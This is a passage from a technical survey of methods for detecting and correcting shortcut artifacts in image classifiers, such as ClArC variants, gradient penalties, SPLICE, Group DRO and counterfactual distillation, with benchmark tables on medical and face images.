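| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points, and R-ClArC avoided nearly all of this loss. This is strong evidence that the projection harms valid features and that applying it selectively limits the harm.

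The results with reflections are more mixed. Applying the correction based on the predicted class improved all three networks, by 8 to 28 points. Correcting only when an artifact was detected helped less, and using that condition alone left ResNet-18 slightly worse than before. For VGG-16, P-ClArC did best because it corrects every image, and every test image had a reflection. The detector for VGG-16 was 93% accurate on held-out images, but it probably missed many of the pasted reflections.

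This test is less circular than adding the CAV to the activations, because the reflections are added to the pixels and have to pass through the network. It still favours the correction somewhat, because Bareeva and colleagues cut reflections out of real photographs and pasted them into others both to create the test images and to compute the CAVs. The CAVs therefore describe the same kind of pasted reflection that appears in the test.

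CAVs computed from existing photographs could be much worse than CAVs computed from pasted examples. For EfficientNet-B0, the cosine similarity between the plaster CAV and the actual shift caused by pasting in a plaster was 0.45 when the CAV came from pasted examples, but −0.08, or almost no alignment, when it came from photographs already in the dataset. Someone who has only cluster labels from SpRAy would have to use the existing photographs, unless they also made masks for pasting.

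R-ClArC can still harm valid features in the images it does correct. Removing a single direction may also leave much of the artifact's influence in place. In ResNet-18, P-ClArC reduced the share of relevance on the pasted reflections only from 23.9% to 19.0%, even though it acted on every image. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and add that the choice of condition isn't always obvious.

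### Changing the direction or the projection

Instead of deciding when to project, one can try to find a direction that overlaps less with other features. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compute CAVs for many concepts together and penalise overlap between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual objective for fitting a CAV to each concept, and each row of *C* is one CAV. The penalty is zero when all the CAVs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If α is too large, the CAVs end up at right angles but no longer represent their concepts.

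To test this, they added a timestamp to 40% of the celebrity photographs with blond hair and 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared in half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. P-ClArC with an ordinary pattern CAV made VGG-16 slightly more robust to the timestamp but much less accurate on clean photographs. With the new CAV, it did well on both, and the CAV's heatmap no longer highlighted the box.

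This is promising, but the method used labels for the box and for 40 facial attributes, and it can only separate the artifact from labelled concepts. An analyst who has just found an unexpected cluster may have no labels for the valid features that need protection.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a different projection, SPLICE, which removes a concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. P-ClArC moves every point at right angles to the boundary it projects onto, but SPLICE can move points at other angles.

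Suppose the artifact shifts activations by (1, 1), the valid feature shifts them by (0, 1), and the next layer has weights (0, 3). An ordinary projection turns the valid shift into (−0.5, 0.5), which halves its effect on the next layer from 3 to 1.5. The slanted projection

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

also removes the artifact's shift completely, but keeps the valid shift at (0, 1) and its effect at 3. This works only if the artifact and the valid feature have different directions. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE mainly on language data, so its value for image artifacts is still uncertain.

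SPLICE also guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the altered activations. According to Holstege and colleagues, R-ClArC and similar fixes give up this guarantee to keep more useful information. The guarantee matters if the activations must not reveal someone's gender, but a skin-lesion network may safely represent a plaster as long as the plaster doesn't affect the diagnosis.

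They also prove that the slant makes no difference if someone then retrains a linear final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, because the new weights can compensate for how the remaining features have moved. P-ClArC keeps the later layers fixed, so they can't compensate, and the choice of projection matters.

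## Correcting a model by penalising relevance or sensitivity

P-ClArC leaves the trained weights as they are, and A-ClArC changes them indirectly, by adding the artifact to images of other classes. A more direct approach is to penalise the network during training for using the artifact. Training normally adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Penalty methods add a second term, which grows with the network's reliance on the artifact:

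$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{artifact}}$$

A higher λ makes the model rely less on the artifact but usually lowers its accuracy on the training images. The methods measure this reliance in different ways, and the measure determines which labels they need and how much computing time they take.

### Input gradients inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each pixel. Their method, RRR for short, needs a mask that is 1 on the artifact's pixels and 0 elsewhere:

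$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is pixel *d* of image *n*, $A_{nd}$ is its mask value and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class *k*. Pixels outside the mask add nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients on the valid features, but nobody knows how large those gradients should be, and a very confident network can have small gradients everywhere.

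One of their tests used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on digits without squares.

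Validation accuracy is a poor way to choose λ because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about equal, and they found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

Only some of the images need masks. On a toy dataset that two rules could solve, masks for about 5% of the images switched the network from one rule to the other. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

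Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without human-made masks. They trained a network, masked the pixels with the largest gradients, trained a second network that had to avoid those pixels, and repeated the process. An expert can then pick the network with the most sensible strategy. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although some later ones went back to using the squares. This method could usefully complement SpRAy when no suspicious cluster turns up.

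### Contributions instead of gradients

RRR is expensive because the penalty already contains a gradient, and training then has to compute the gradient of that gradient. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid this with contextual decomposition. This method splits a class score into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder γ, and carries both parts forward through the network layer by layer. If the score is 7 and a plaster accounts for 4 of it, β is 4 and γ is 3. Their penalty, CDEP, compares β with a target:

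$$L_{\text{CDEP}} = \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

*S* is a group of pixels in image *i*, and the target *e* is zero for an artifact. In practice, the method first rescales the scores so that they behave like probabilities.

CDEP needs the same kind of mask as RRR. To mask the coloured plasters in skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues used software that split each picture into segments and marked those that differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This saves a lot of drawing by hand, but the rule would probably need changing for darker skin.

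About half the benign lesions in their data had a plaster next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. On test photographs without plasters, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. The simplest correction, leaving the plaster images out of training, gave 0.88, so CDEP's advantage over it was small. The test couldn't include the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a plaster. RRR lowered the AUC to 0.75, but memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from tuning it properly. On the digits with grey squares, RRR did slightly better than CDEP, with 99.0% against 97.2%.

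A penalty applies only to features that somebody has masked. The network trained with CDEP still used rulers, which had not been masked and appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

Rieger and colleagues also tested their method on digits in which each class had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in the test. A mask can't separate colour from shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while accuracy with RRR stayed at 0.2%. An accuracy of 31.0% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the network still got more than two thirds of the digits wrong.

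CDEP saves the most time when the early layers stay fixed and only the last ones train. When Rieger and colleagues trained a whole network on the digits with grey squares, CDEP was slower than RRR. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with RRR and 4.7 without a penalty.

### Sensitivity along the artifact's direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, moved the penalty from the pixels to a hidden layer. Their method, RR-ClArC, takes the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations *a* and multiplies it by the artifact's CAV, *v*:

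$$L_{\text{RR}} = \left( \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v \right)^2$$

The product says how fast the output changes when the activations move a little in the artifact's direction. Squaring it penalises changes either way.

To compute the CAV, RR-ClArC needs only yes-or-no artifact labels, which a SpRAy cluster provides. It also works for artifacts with no fixed place in the image. For a change in brightness, an RRR mask would have to cover the whole image, so the penalty would discourage the network from using anything in it. Brightness may still have its own direction in a hidden layer. As with A-ClArC, the layers up to and including that one have to stay fixed during the correction.

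For a network with several classes, Dreyer and colleagues give each class a weight:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \left( \nabla_a \left[ m \cdot f(a) \right] \cdot v \right)^2$$

Setting *m* to 1 for "canoe" and 0 for every other class would stop the network from using water to recognise canoes, but still let it use water to recognise lakesides. P-ClArC and A-ClArC can't limit the correction to one class in this way because they change the activations that all classes share.

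To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues set each weight to 1 or −1 at random for each class and image. If every weight were 1, effects in opposite directions would cancel. For example, if a step along *v* raises one class score by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum is zero and so is the penalty. With random weights, the two effects add up to 4 or −4 half the time, which gives a penalty of 16.

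RR-ClArC adds a moderate amount of training time, and less than RRR. With RR-ClArC, VGG-16 took about 20% longer to train than with ordinary training, and with RRR it took 73% longer. For EfficientNet-B0 on skin photographs, RR-ClArC took 2.5% longer than ordinary training, while RRR took 13 times as long.

### The penalty on a linear model

Take the tilted model from the previous section, with weights *w* = (2, 3) and the artifact direction *v* = (1, 0). The gradient of a linear score is just *w*, so the penalty is the square of the first weight, 2² = 4. Its slope with respect to that weight is 2 × 2 = 4. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one training step lowers the first weight by 0.4:

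| Step | First weight | Second weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3 | 1.64 |

Each step multiplies the first weight by 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged. With enough steps, the penalty alone would lead to (0, 3), the same weights P-ClArC reaches in one calculation.

In real training, the classification loss acts alongside the penalty. It can raise the second weight to make up for the lost shortcut, but it also pulls the first weight back up, since the artifact still helps on the training images. If that pull had a constant strength of 0.4, the first weight would settle where 2λ*w*₁ = 0.4, which is 0.2 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10. The penalty therefore reduces the model's use of the artifact but does not eliminate it.

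A poor CAV harms the model here too. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the penalty alone would drive the weights towards (−0.16, 0.12), leaving almost no weight on the valid feature.

### How RR-ClArC did in its first tests

Dreyer and colleagues tested three networks on four artifacts. They planted three of the artifacts: extra brightness in hand X-rays of one age group, a timestamp on half the ImageNet pictures of tench (a fish), and a barely visible text message encoded in the last binary digits of the pixel values of melanoma photographs. The fourth occurred naturally in a collection of celebrity photographs, where people with shirt collars are rarely blond, and the networks used collars as evidence against blond hair.

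They trained each network for ten more passes through the data and then measured its accuracy on images with the artifact. They altered the pixels of every test image for the planted artifacts, and used real photographs of people wearing collars for the collar artifact.

| Artifact | Network | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | VGG-16 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
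| Brightness | ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 47.9% | 70.7% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
| Brightness | EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 35.1% | 54.2% | 70.3% |
| Hidden message | VGG-16 | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Hidden message | ResNet-18 | 56.8% | 61.1% | 59.9% | 65.0% | 71.2% |
| Hidden message | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9% | 68.7% | 29.6% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Timestamp | VGG-16 | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
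| Timestamp | ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 59.1% | 61.7% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2% | 59.1% | 54.6% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Collar | VGG-16 | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Collar | ResNet-18 | 58.3% | 74.7% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| Collar | EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.6% | 77.6% |

RR-ClArC came first or joint first in every row. Its lead over A-ClArC was largest for brightness, at 9 to 17 points, and small for the timestamp. Its lead over RRR on collars was too small to mean much, given standard errors of mostly two to three points. RRR did little to correct for brightness, as expected from the argument about masks.

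The correction lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 84.2% to 78.7% on clean skin photographs, and from 96.6% to 92.0% on the ordinary test set of celebrity photographs. In most other cases the loss was under two points. P-ClArC was far less predictable. It barely changed accuracy on clean images in several cases, but cut EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%.

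The timestamp test was partly a backdoor, because Dreyer and colleagues also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them "tench" to make the networks respond more strongly. Planted artifacts also favour the pattern CAVs that the team used. The collar results are therefore the best guide to natural shortcuts.

Tuning λ could be a problem in practice. On the same hand X-rays, the best λ was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy on images with the artifact rises with λ up to a point and then falls, so someone without a good validation set could easily choose a poor value.

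To test the class weights, Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 ImageNet classes, including "digital clock" and "scoreboard", whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp. Correcting VGG-16 with A-ClArC or P-ClArC lowered accuracy on these classes, but using RR-ClArC aimed only at "tench" did not.

Benchmarks of correction methods mostly left RR-ClArC out until Delzer and Bender tested it independently in 2026, using both true artifact labels and labels from SpRAy.

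### Diseased leaves on agar

An earlier study, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), combined clustering, an expert's judgement and a penalty. The researchers trained networks to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with a fungus, using 2,410 images of small leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel. One network used ordinary colour images, and the other used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high because about half the infected samples had no visible spots.

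They computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which shows the relevant regions of the last convolutional layer, and clustered them much as SpRAy does. The hyperspectral network recognised healthy samples by the leaf but infected ones by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar reflected light differently in the two groups. The researchers had already seen these two strategies in single heatmaps and adjusted the clustering to separate them, so the clusters summarised a known problem.

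A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the masks simply marked everything except the leaf as off limits. Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the networks with an RRR penalty on the gradients at the last convolutional layer. The hyperspectral network's accuracy fell to 95%, and its heatmaps moved to the leaf, often to the spots.

The fall in accuracy was to be expected, because the agar could also be used to predict the label in the test images. To check whether the correction had worked, the researchers replaced everything outside the leaf with a uniform background.

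| Replacement for the background | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The 50% is no better than guessing, so the original network could fail completely when the agar looked different.

The colour network was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, but it still used the background at every λ from 0.1 to 1,000. This is probably because the leaf offers less information in three colours than in the full spectrum, so the network had no equally good strategy to switch to.

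Schramowski and colleagues also tried the penalty on the copyright tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs. The tag lost its relevance, and accuracy on a subset of five classes fell from 78% to 73%.

### Why a low penalty can be misleading

All these methods assume that a network with a better explanation also behaves better, but an explanation can change while the predictions stay the same. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) added an explanation term to the loss, as RRR and CDEP do, but used it to produce misleading heatmaps. They succeeded with LRP and Grad-CAM on three standard networks, with very little loss of accuracy. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a manipulated model can reproduce arbitrary target explanations while keeping the same class probabilities on all the data.

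Small changes to the image can have a similar effect. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports that imperceptible changes can alter a heatmap drastically without affecting the network's output, and traces this largely to the strong curvature of the network's function. Smoothing the explanation reduces this vulnerability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists the problem among the established results about gradient-based explanations.

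These are deliberate attacks, but a correction could run into the same problem by accident. The classification loss still rewards using the artifact on the training images, so the cheapest way to lower the total loss may be to flatten the gradient at those images and keep the shortcut. Suppose a network's score depends on the strength *t* of a watermark like this:

$$f(t) = t - \frac{\sin(2\pi t)}{2\pi}$$

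The slope is 1 − cos(2π*t*), which is zero at *t* = 0 (no watermark) and *t* = 1 (full watermark). If every training image has either no watermark or a full one, the gradient penalty is zero even though adding the watermark raises the score from 0 to 1.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. Unless the function is very smooth, its output can change in proportion to the change in the irrelevant feature, even if its slope with respect to that feature is zero at every training point. The same happened in a small neural network. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this, but that much smoothing can also stop a network from learning valid details.

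Their remedy is to change the artifact's pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

Here *m* is the mask, ε is a change of at most κ per pixel, and ℓ is the classification loss for the correct label *y*. This tests the network between and beyond the training images. It works less well when many pixels are irrelevant, because the search for the worst change becomes too hard. Heo and colleagues got the best results by combining perturbations with a gradient penalty, which reduced errors by 20 to 90% compared with the best earlier method. But the method needs masks, so it doesn't apply directly to artifacts known only as a direction.

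Evidence from medical images also weakens the case that good heatmaps go with good predictions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on chest X-rays in which 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital dataset, or from one camera position, and reversed the correlation in the test data. They compared RRR with two related methods. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the relevant region. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside that region and penalises any change in the hidden activations. The overlap in the table measures how well the heatmaps matched the region an expert would use.

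| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff made the best predictions despite having the worst heatmaps, while GradMask had the best heatmaps but did no better than guessing. On simple synthetic images, heatmaps and predictions improved together. Viviano and colleagues point out that a confounder can also lie inside the relevant region, where none of these penalties would affect it. Their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test data were extreme, so the results don't rule out a link between better heatmaps and better predictions in other settings.

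The best way to answer the objection is to change the artifact in the image and see how the predictions change. Dreyer and colleagues did this with the planted artifacts, and Schramowski and colleagues with the agar. A penalty that merely disguised the shortcut would not have raised accuracy in these tests. The tests also show how much a corrected model still relies on the shortcut. With RR-ClArC, VGG-16 was almost as accurate on brightened hand X-rays as on clean ones, but the hidden message still lowered its accuracy on skin photographs by 17 points.

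Low sensitivity along the CAV is much weaker evidence, because RR-ClArC directly minimises it. EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity along the collar CAV rounded to zero after correction, but the collars' share of the relevance fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. Pahde and colleagues likewise found that A-ClArC made networks less sensitive to artifacts but barely reduced the artifacts' relevance.

Part of the explanation may be that the CAV misses some of the artifact. If the layers after the chosen one are linear, a zero gradient along *v* guarantees that no step along *v* changes the output. But suppose *v* is (1, 0), the penalty has changed the weights from (2, 3) to (0, 3), and a real collar shifts the activations by (1, 0.5). The penalty is then zero, but the collar still changes the score by 1.5.

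## How well the corrections held up in side-by-side comparisons

### What a fair test measures

Each correction method is built to reduce a particular quantity, such as the gradient inside a mask or the sensitivity along a CAV. The method will usually do well on that quantity, so comparing methods requires other measurements.

The most direct measurement is accuracy on poisoned test images, where the artifact has been added to images from every class. If every skin photograph has a plaster, the plaster carries no information about the diagnosis, and a network that relies on it will classify too many lesions as harmless. Accuracy on clean images, without the artifact, is also needed, because a network that gives the same output for every image would be unaffected by plasters but useless for diagnosis.

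Researchers also measure how much relevance remains on the artifact. This measure works on unedited photographs, but it can rank corrections differently from accuracy. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde and colleagues added a short text to 10% of the melanoma photographs in a skin-lesion dataset. On EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy on photographs with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, although the text's share of the relevance rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. RRR cut that share to 24.6%, but accuracy only reached 65.9%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC encourages a network to develop other strategies without directly penalising its use of the artifact. A-ClArC was the better correction here, because the prediction matters more to a patient than the heatmap.

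Some artifacts, such as follicle size, are hard to add to an image, so researchers report group accuracies on real images for them. This works well if the minority groups in the test set are large enough.

Another option is to change how strongly the artifact correlates with the class. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests every network on three versions of the test data, in which the correlation is unchanged, removed or reversed. If an artifact matches the class in 98% of the original images, a network that relies only on the artifact has accuracies of 98%, 50% and 2%. A network that ignores the artifact should do about equally well on all three.

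### Why ordinary accuracy can fall after a good correction

The invented pneumonia classifier from the start of this report was right on 98% of its 2,000 test scans because it used the metal token. Suppose a correction makes it ignore the token and diagnose 90% of the scans correctly in every group. Its average group accuracy rises from 52% to 90%, but its overall accuracy falls from 98% to 90%.

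If the minority groups make up a share *m* of the test set, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1 - m)\,a_{\text{majority}} + m\,a_{\text{minority}}$$

Because *m* is 0.02 here, the minority groups' 85-point improvement adds only 1.7 points to overall accuracy, while the majority groups' 9.9-point loss subtracts 9.7 points. Someone who picked the network with the best ordinary test accuracy would therefore keep the one that uses the shortcut. A correction can raise overall accuracy on this test set only if the minority groups gain more than 49 times as many points as the majority groups lose.

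A fall in accuracy is not evidence that a correction worked, because damage to valid features also lowers accuracy. A successful correction is expected to lower accuracy on images where the artifact used to help, but large losses on clean images suggest such damage.

### Repeated detection and repair

*Reveal to Revise* was an early attempt to connect all the steps. Its method finds a shortcut, labels and locates the artifact, corrects the network, tests it on poisoned data, and then starts over by searching the corrected network for shortcuts. Repeating the process makes sense because a network that loses one shortcut may start using another.

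Pahde and colleagues compared four corrections on skin photographs and hand X-rays. They retrained only the last fully connected layers, for ten passes through the data, and gave the uncorrected networks the same extra training. The table shows accuracy when every test image contained the planted text. In training, half of the X-rays from the youngest age group contained the text.

| Images | Network | Uncorrected | RRR | CDEP | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
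|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | VGG-16 | 19.1% | 32.4% | 18.9% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 35.6% | 75.7% | 59.4% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| Skin | EfficientNet-B0 | 30.2% | 65.9% | – | 29.8% | 79.4% |
| Hands | VGG-16 | 13.6% | 58.5% | 23.4% | 25.0% | 64.7% |
| Hands | ResNet-18 | 64.9% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Hands | EfficientNet-B0 | 60.3% | 65.5% | – | 61.1% | 64.9% |

RRR was the most consistent method, and P-ClArC hardly helped. On the hand X-rays, P-ClArC also lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the original test set from 80.3% to 58.8%. No method did well with VGG-16 on skin photographs. Pahde and colleagues think the text's signal was so strong there that retraining the last layers could not produce another strategy.

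The gains on natural artifacts were much smaller. With plasters pasted into the skin photographs, the best correction raised VGG-16's accuracy from 71.5% to 74.4%, and the other two networks gained less than one percentage point. Some of the remaining errors may come from lesions partly hidden under a plaster.

To demonstrate the loop, Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct VGG-16 for skin markers, then plasters, then rulers. They kept each earlier penalty in place so that the network wouldn't start relying again on an artifact they had already corrected for.

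| Corrected so far | Relevance: marker | Relevance: plaster | Relevance: ruler | Accuracy: marker | Accuracy: plaster | Accuracy: ruler | Accuracy: original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Marker | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Marker, plaster | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
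| Marker, plaster, ruler | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

The corrections did not undo each other, and accuracy on the original test set barely changed. Penalising skin markers also reduced the relevance assigned to plasters by ten points, probably because the network used some of the same hidden units for both. After the second step, the plaster photographs no longer formed a cluster in SpRAy. Accuracy improved by a modest one to three points per artifact.

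Pahde and colleagues saw no new shortcuts appear during the loop. They expect that some could appear if more of the network were retrained, which may be necessary for strong shortcuts such as the planted text in VGG-16.

### Medical images, heart recordings and a transformer

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde and colleagues ran a broader comparison that included RR-ClArC and R-ClArC. They added a black microscope surround to 20% of the melanoma photographs, a timestamp to 10% of the images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to 10% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. They tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other.

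The table gives accuracy with the artifact in every test image. RRR has no result for brightness because a mask can't isolate it.

| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | R-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Surround | 25% | 73% | 58% | 59% | 64% |
| VGG-16 | Timestamp | 67% | 96% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| VGG-16 | Brightness | 53% | – | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | Surround | 28% | 51% | 59% | 60% | 76% |
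| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 62% | 82% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 44% | – | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| ViT | Surround | 27% | 59% | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| ViT | Timestamp | 42% | 54% | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| ViT | Brightness | 25% | – | 32% | 32% | 31% |

All the methods helped considerably on the two convolutional networks. RR-ClArC was best on ResNet-50, where it brought accuracy on the timestamp and brightness images to within three percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. On VGG-16, RRR did better than RR-ClArC with the surround.

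P-ClArC again damaged valid features, cutting VGG-16's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 85% to 42%. The corrected network was therefore more accurate on photographs with the surround than on those without it. R-ClArC kept accuracy on clean photographs at 84% and matched P-ClArC's accuracy on the poisoned ones, which strongly supports applying the projection selectively.

The three ClArC methods mostly failed on the transformer. RR-ClArC reduced the model's sensitivity along the CAV to zero for all three artifacts, as intended, but accuracy on poisoned images rose by at most six points. One possible reason is the choice of layer. Pahde and colleagues took the transformer's CAVs from its last layer when searching for affected images, and if they also made the corrections there, there was almost nothing left to retrain after that layer. RRR helped more, especially with the surround, but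 still left the transformer well below its clean accuracies of 81% and 93%.

These results are a reason for caution in applying findings from convolutional networks to transformers, but they cover only one transformer architecture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead breaks the network's computation into individual features and switches off one hand-picked feature for each of seven ImageNet classes, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. This doesn't require a CAV, but a person still has to recognise which feature is spurious.

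Pahde and colleagues also tested RRR with masks computed automatically from a CAV. On VGG-16, these masks worked almost as well as the true ones, even though the automatic masks missed most of the surround. Accuracy was 73% on the surround and 95% on the timestamp. On ResNet-50, accuracy was six to eight points lower with the automatic masks than with the true ones.

A fourth test used electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and a one-dimensional convolutional network. Half of the recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle had a second of constant noise in one channel. Adding the noise to every test recording lowered overall accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but the network then diagnosed the condition in 43% of the recordings from people who didn't have it. This false positive rate fell to 32% with RRR, 9% with RR-ClArC and 2% with P-ClArC. P-ClArC did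 best, and it did not reduce accuracy on clean recordings.

### Reweighting, Group DRO and CFKD

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three methods that use neither a relevance map nor a CAV. All five methods started from the same uncorrected ResNet-18s, which were trained from random weights, one for each of nine settings (the follicles and both versions of the other four datasets).

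**Deep feature reweighting** (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the valid features but gives the artifact too much weight in its last layer. It retrains that layer on a small dataset with the same number of images from each group, so the artifact no longer predicts the class. Its developers recommend using images that the network was not trained on.

**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (Group DRO) tries to make the network as good as possible on its worst group instead of on average:

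$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss in group *g* and θ stands for the network's weights. In practice, training uses all the groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group, gives small groups extra weight. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. A large network can memorise 8 images, so Group DRO also needs a strong penalty on large weights.

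Bender and others introduced **counterfactual knowledge distillation** (CFKD) in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). CFKD uses a counterfactual explainer to create new training images. A teacher then decides whether a change that switched the network's answer also changed the correct label.

In the earlier example of an unsmiling face with a bolder watermark, the teacher sees that the mouth is the same, so CFKD adds the new image to the training set with the label "not smiling". The training data lacked this combination. If the explainer adds a smile instead, the teacher agrees with the network's new answer. The original version of CFKD also added these images, with the new label. Delzer and Bender left them out because they mostly belong to groups that are already large.

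The teacher only has to know the classes, so nobody needs to name or label the artifact. CFKD works even when a minority group is empty, while reweighting and Group DRO can't run in that case. CFKD chooses between versions of the corrected network by their feedback accuracy, the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the explainer changes the mouth in 300 of 1,000 faces and only the watermark in the other 700, the feedback accuracy is 30%. It should rise as the network comes to rely on the mouth.

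CFKD was the slowest of the five methods. It needs a generative model that can produce realistic images, and Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. P-ClArC usually took one or two minutes. Group DRO needed several hundred passes through the data but never took more than two hours. RR-ClArC sometimes needed over 200 passes, and finding a good combination of its many settings took a lot of computation.

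### Results with true artifact labels

The table shows average group accuracy on the test images when every method that needs artifact labels was given the true ones. The last row is the mean over the nine settings.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
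| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
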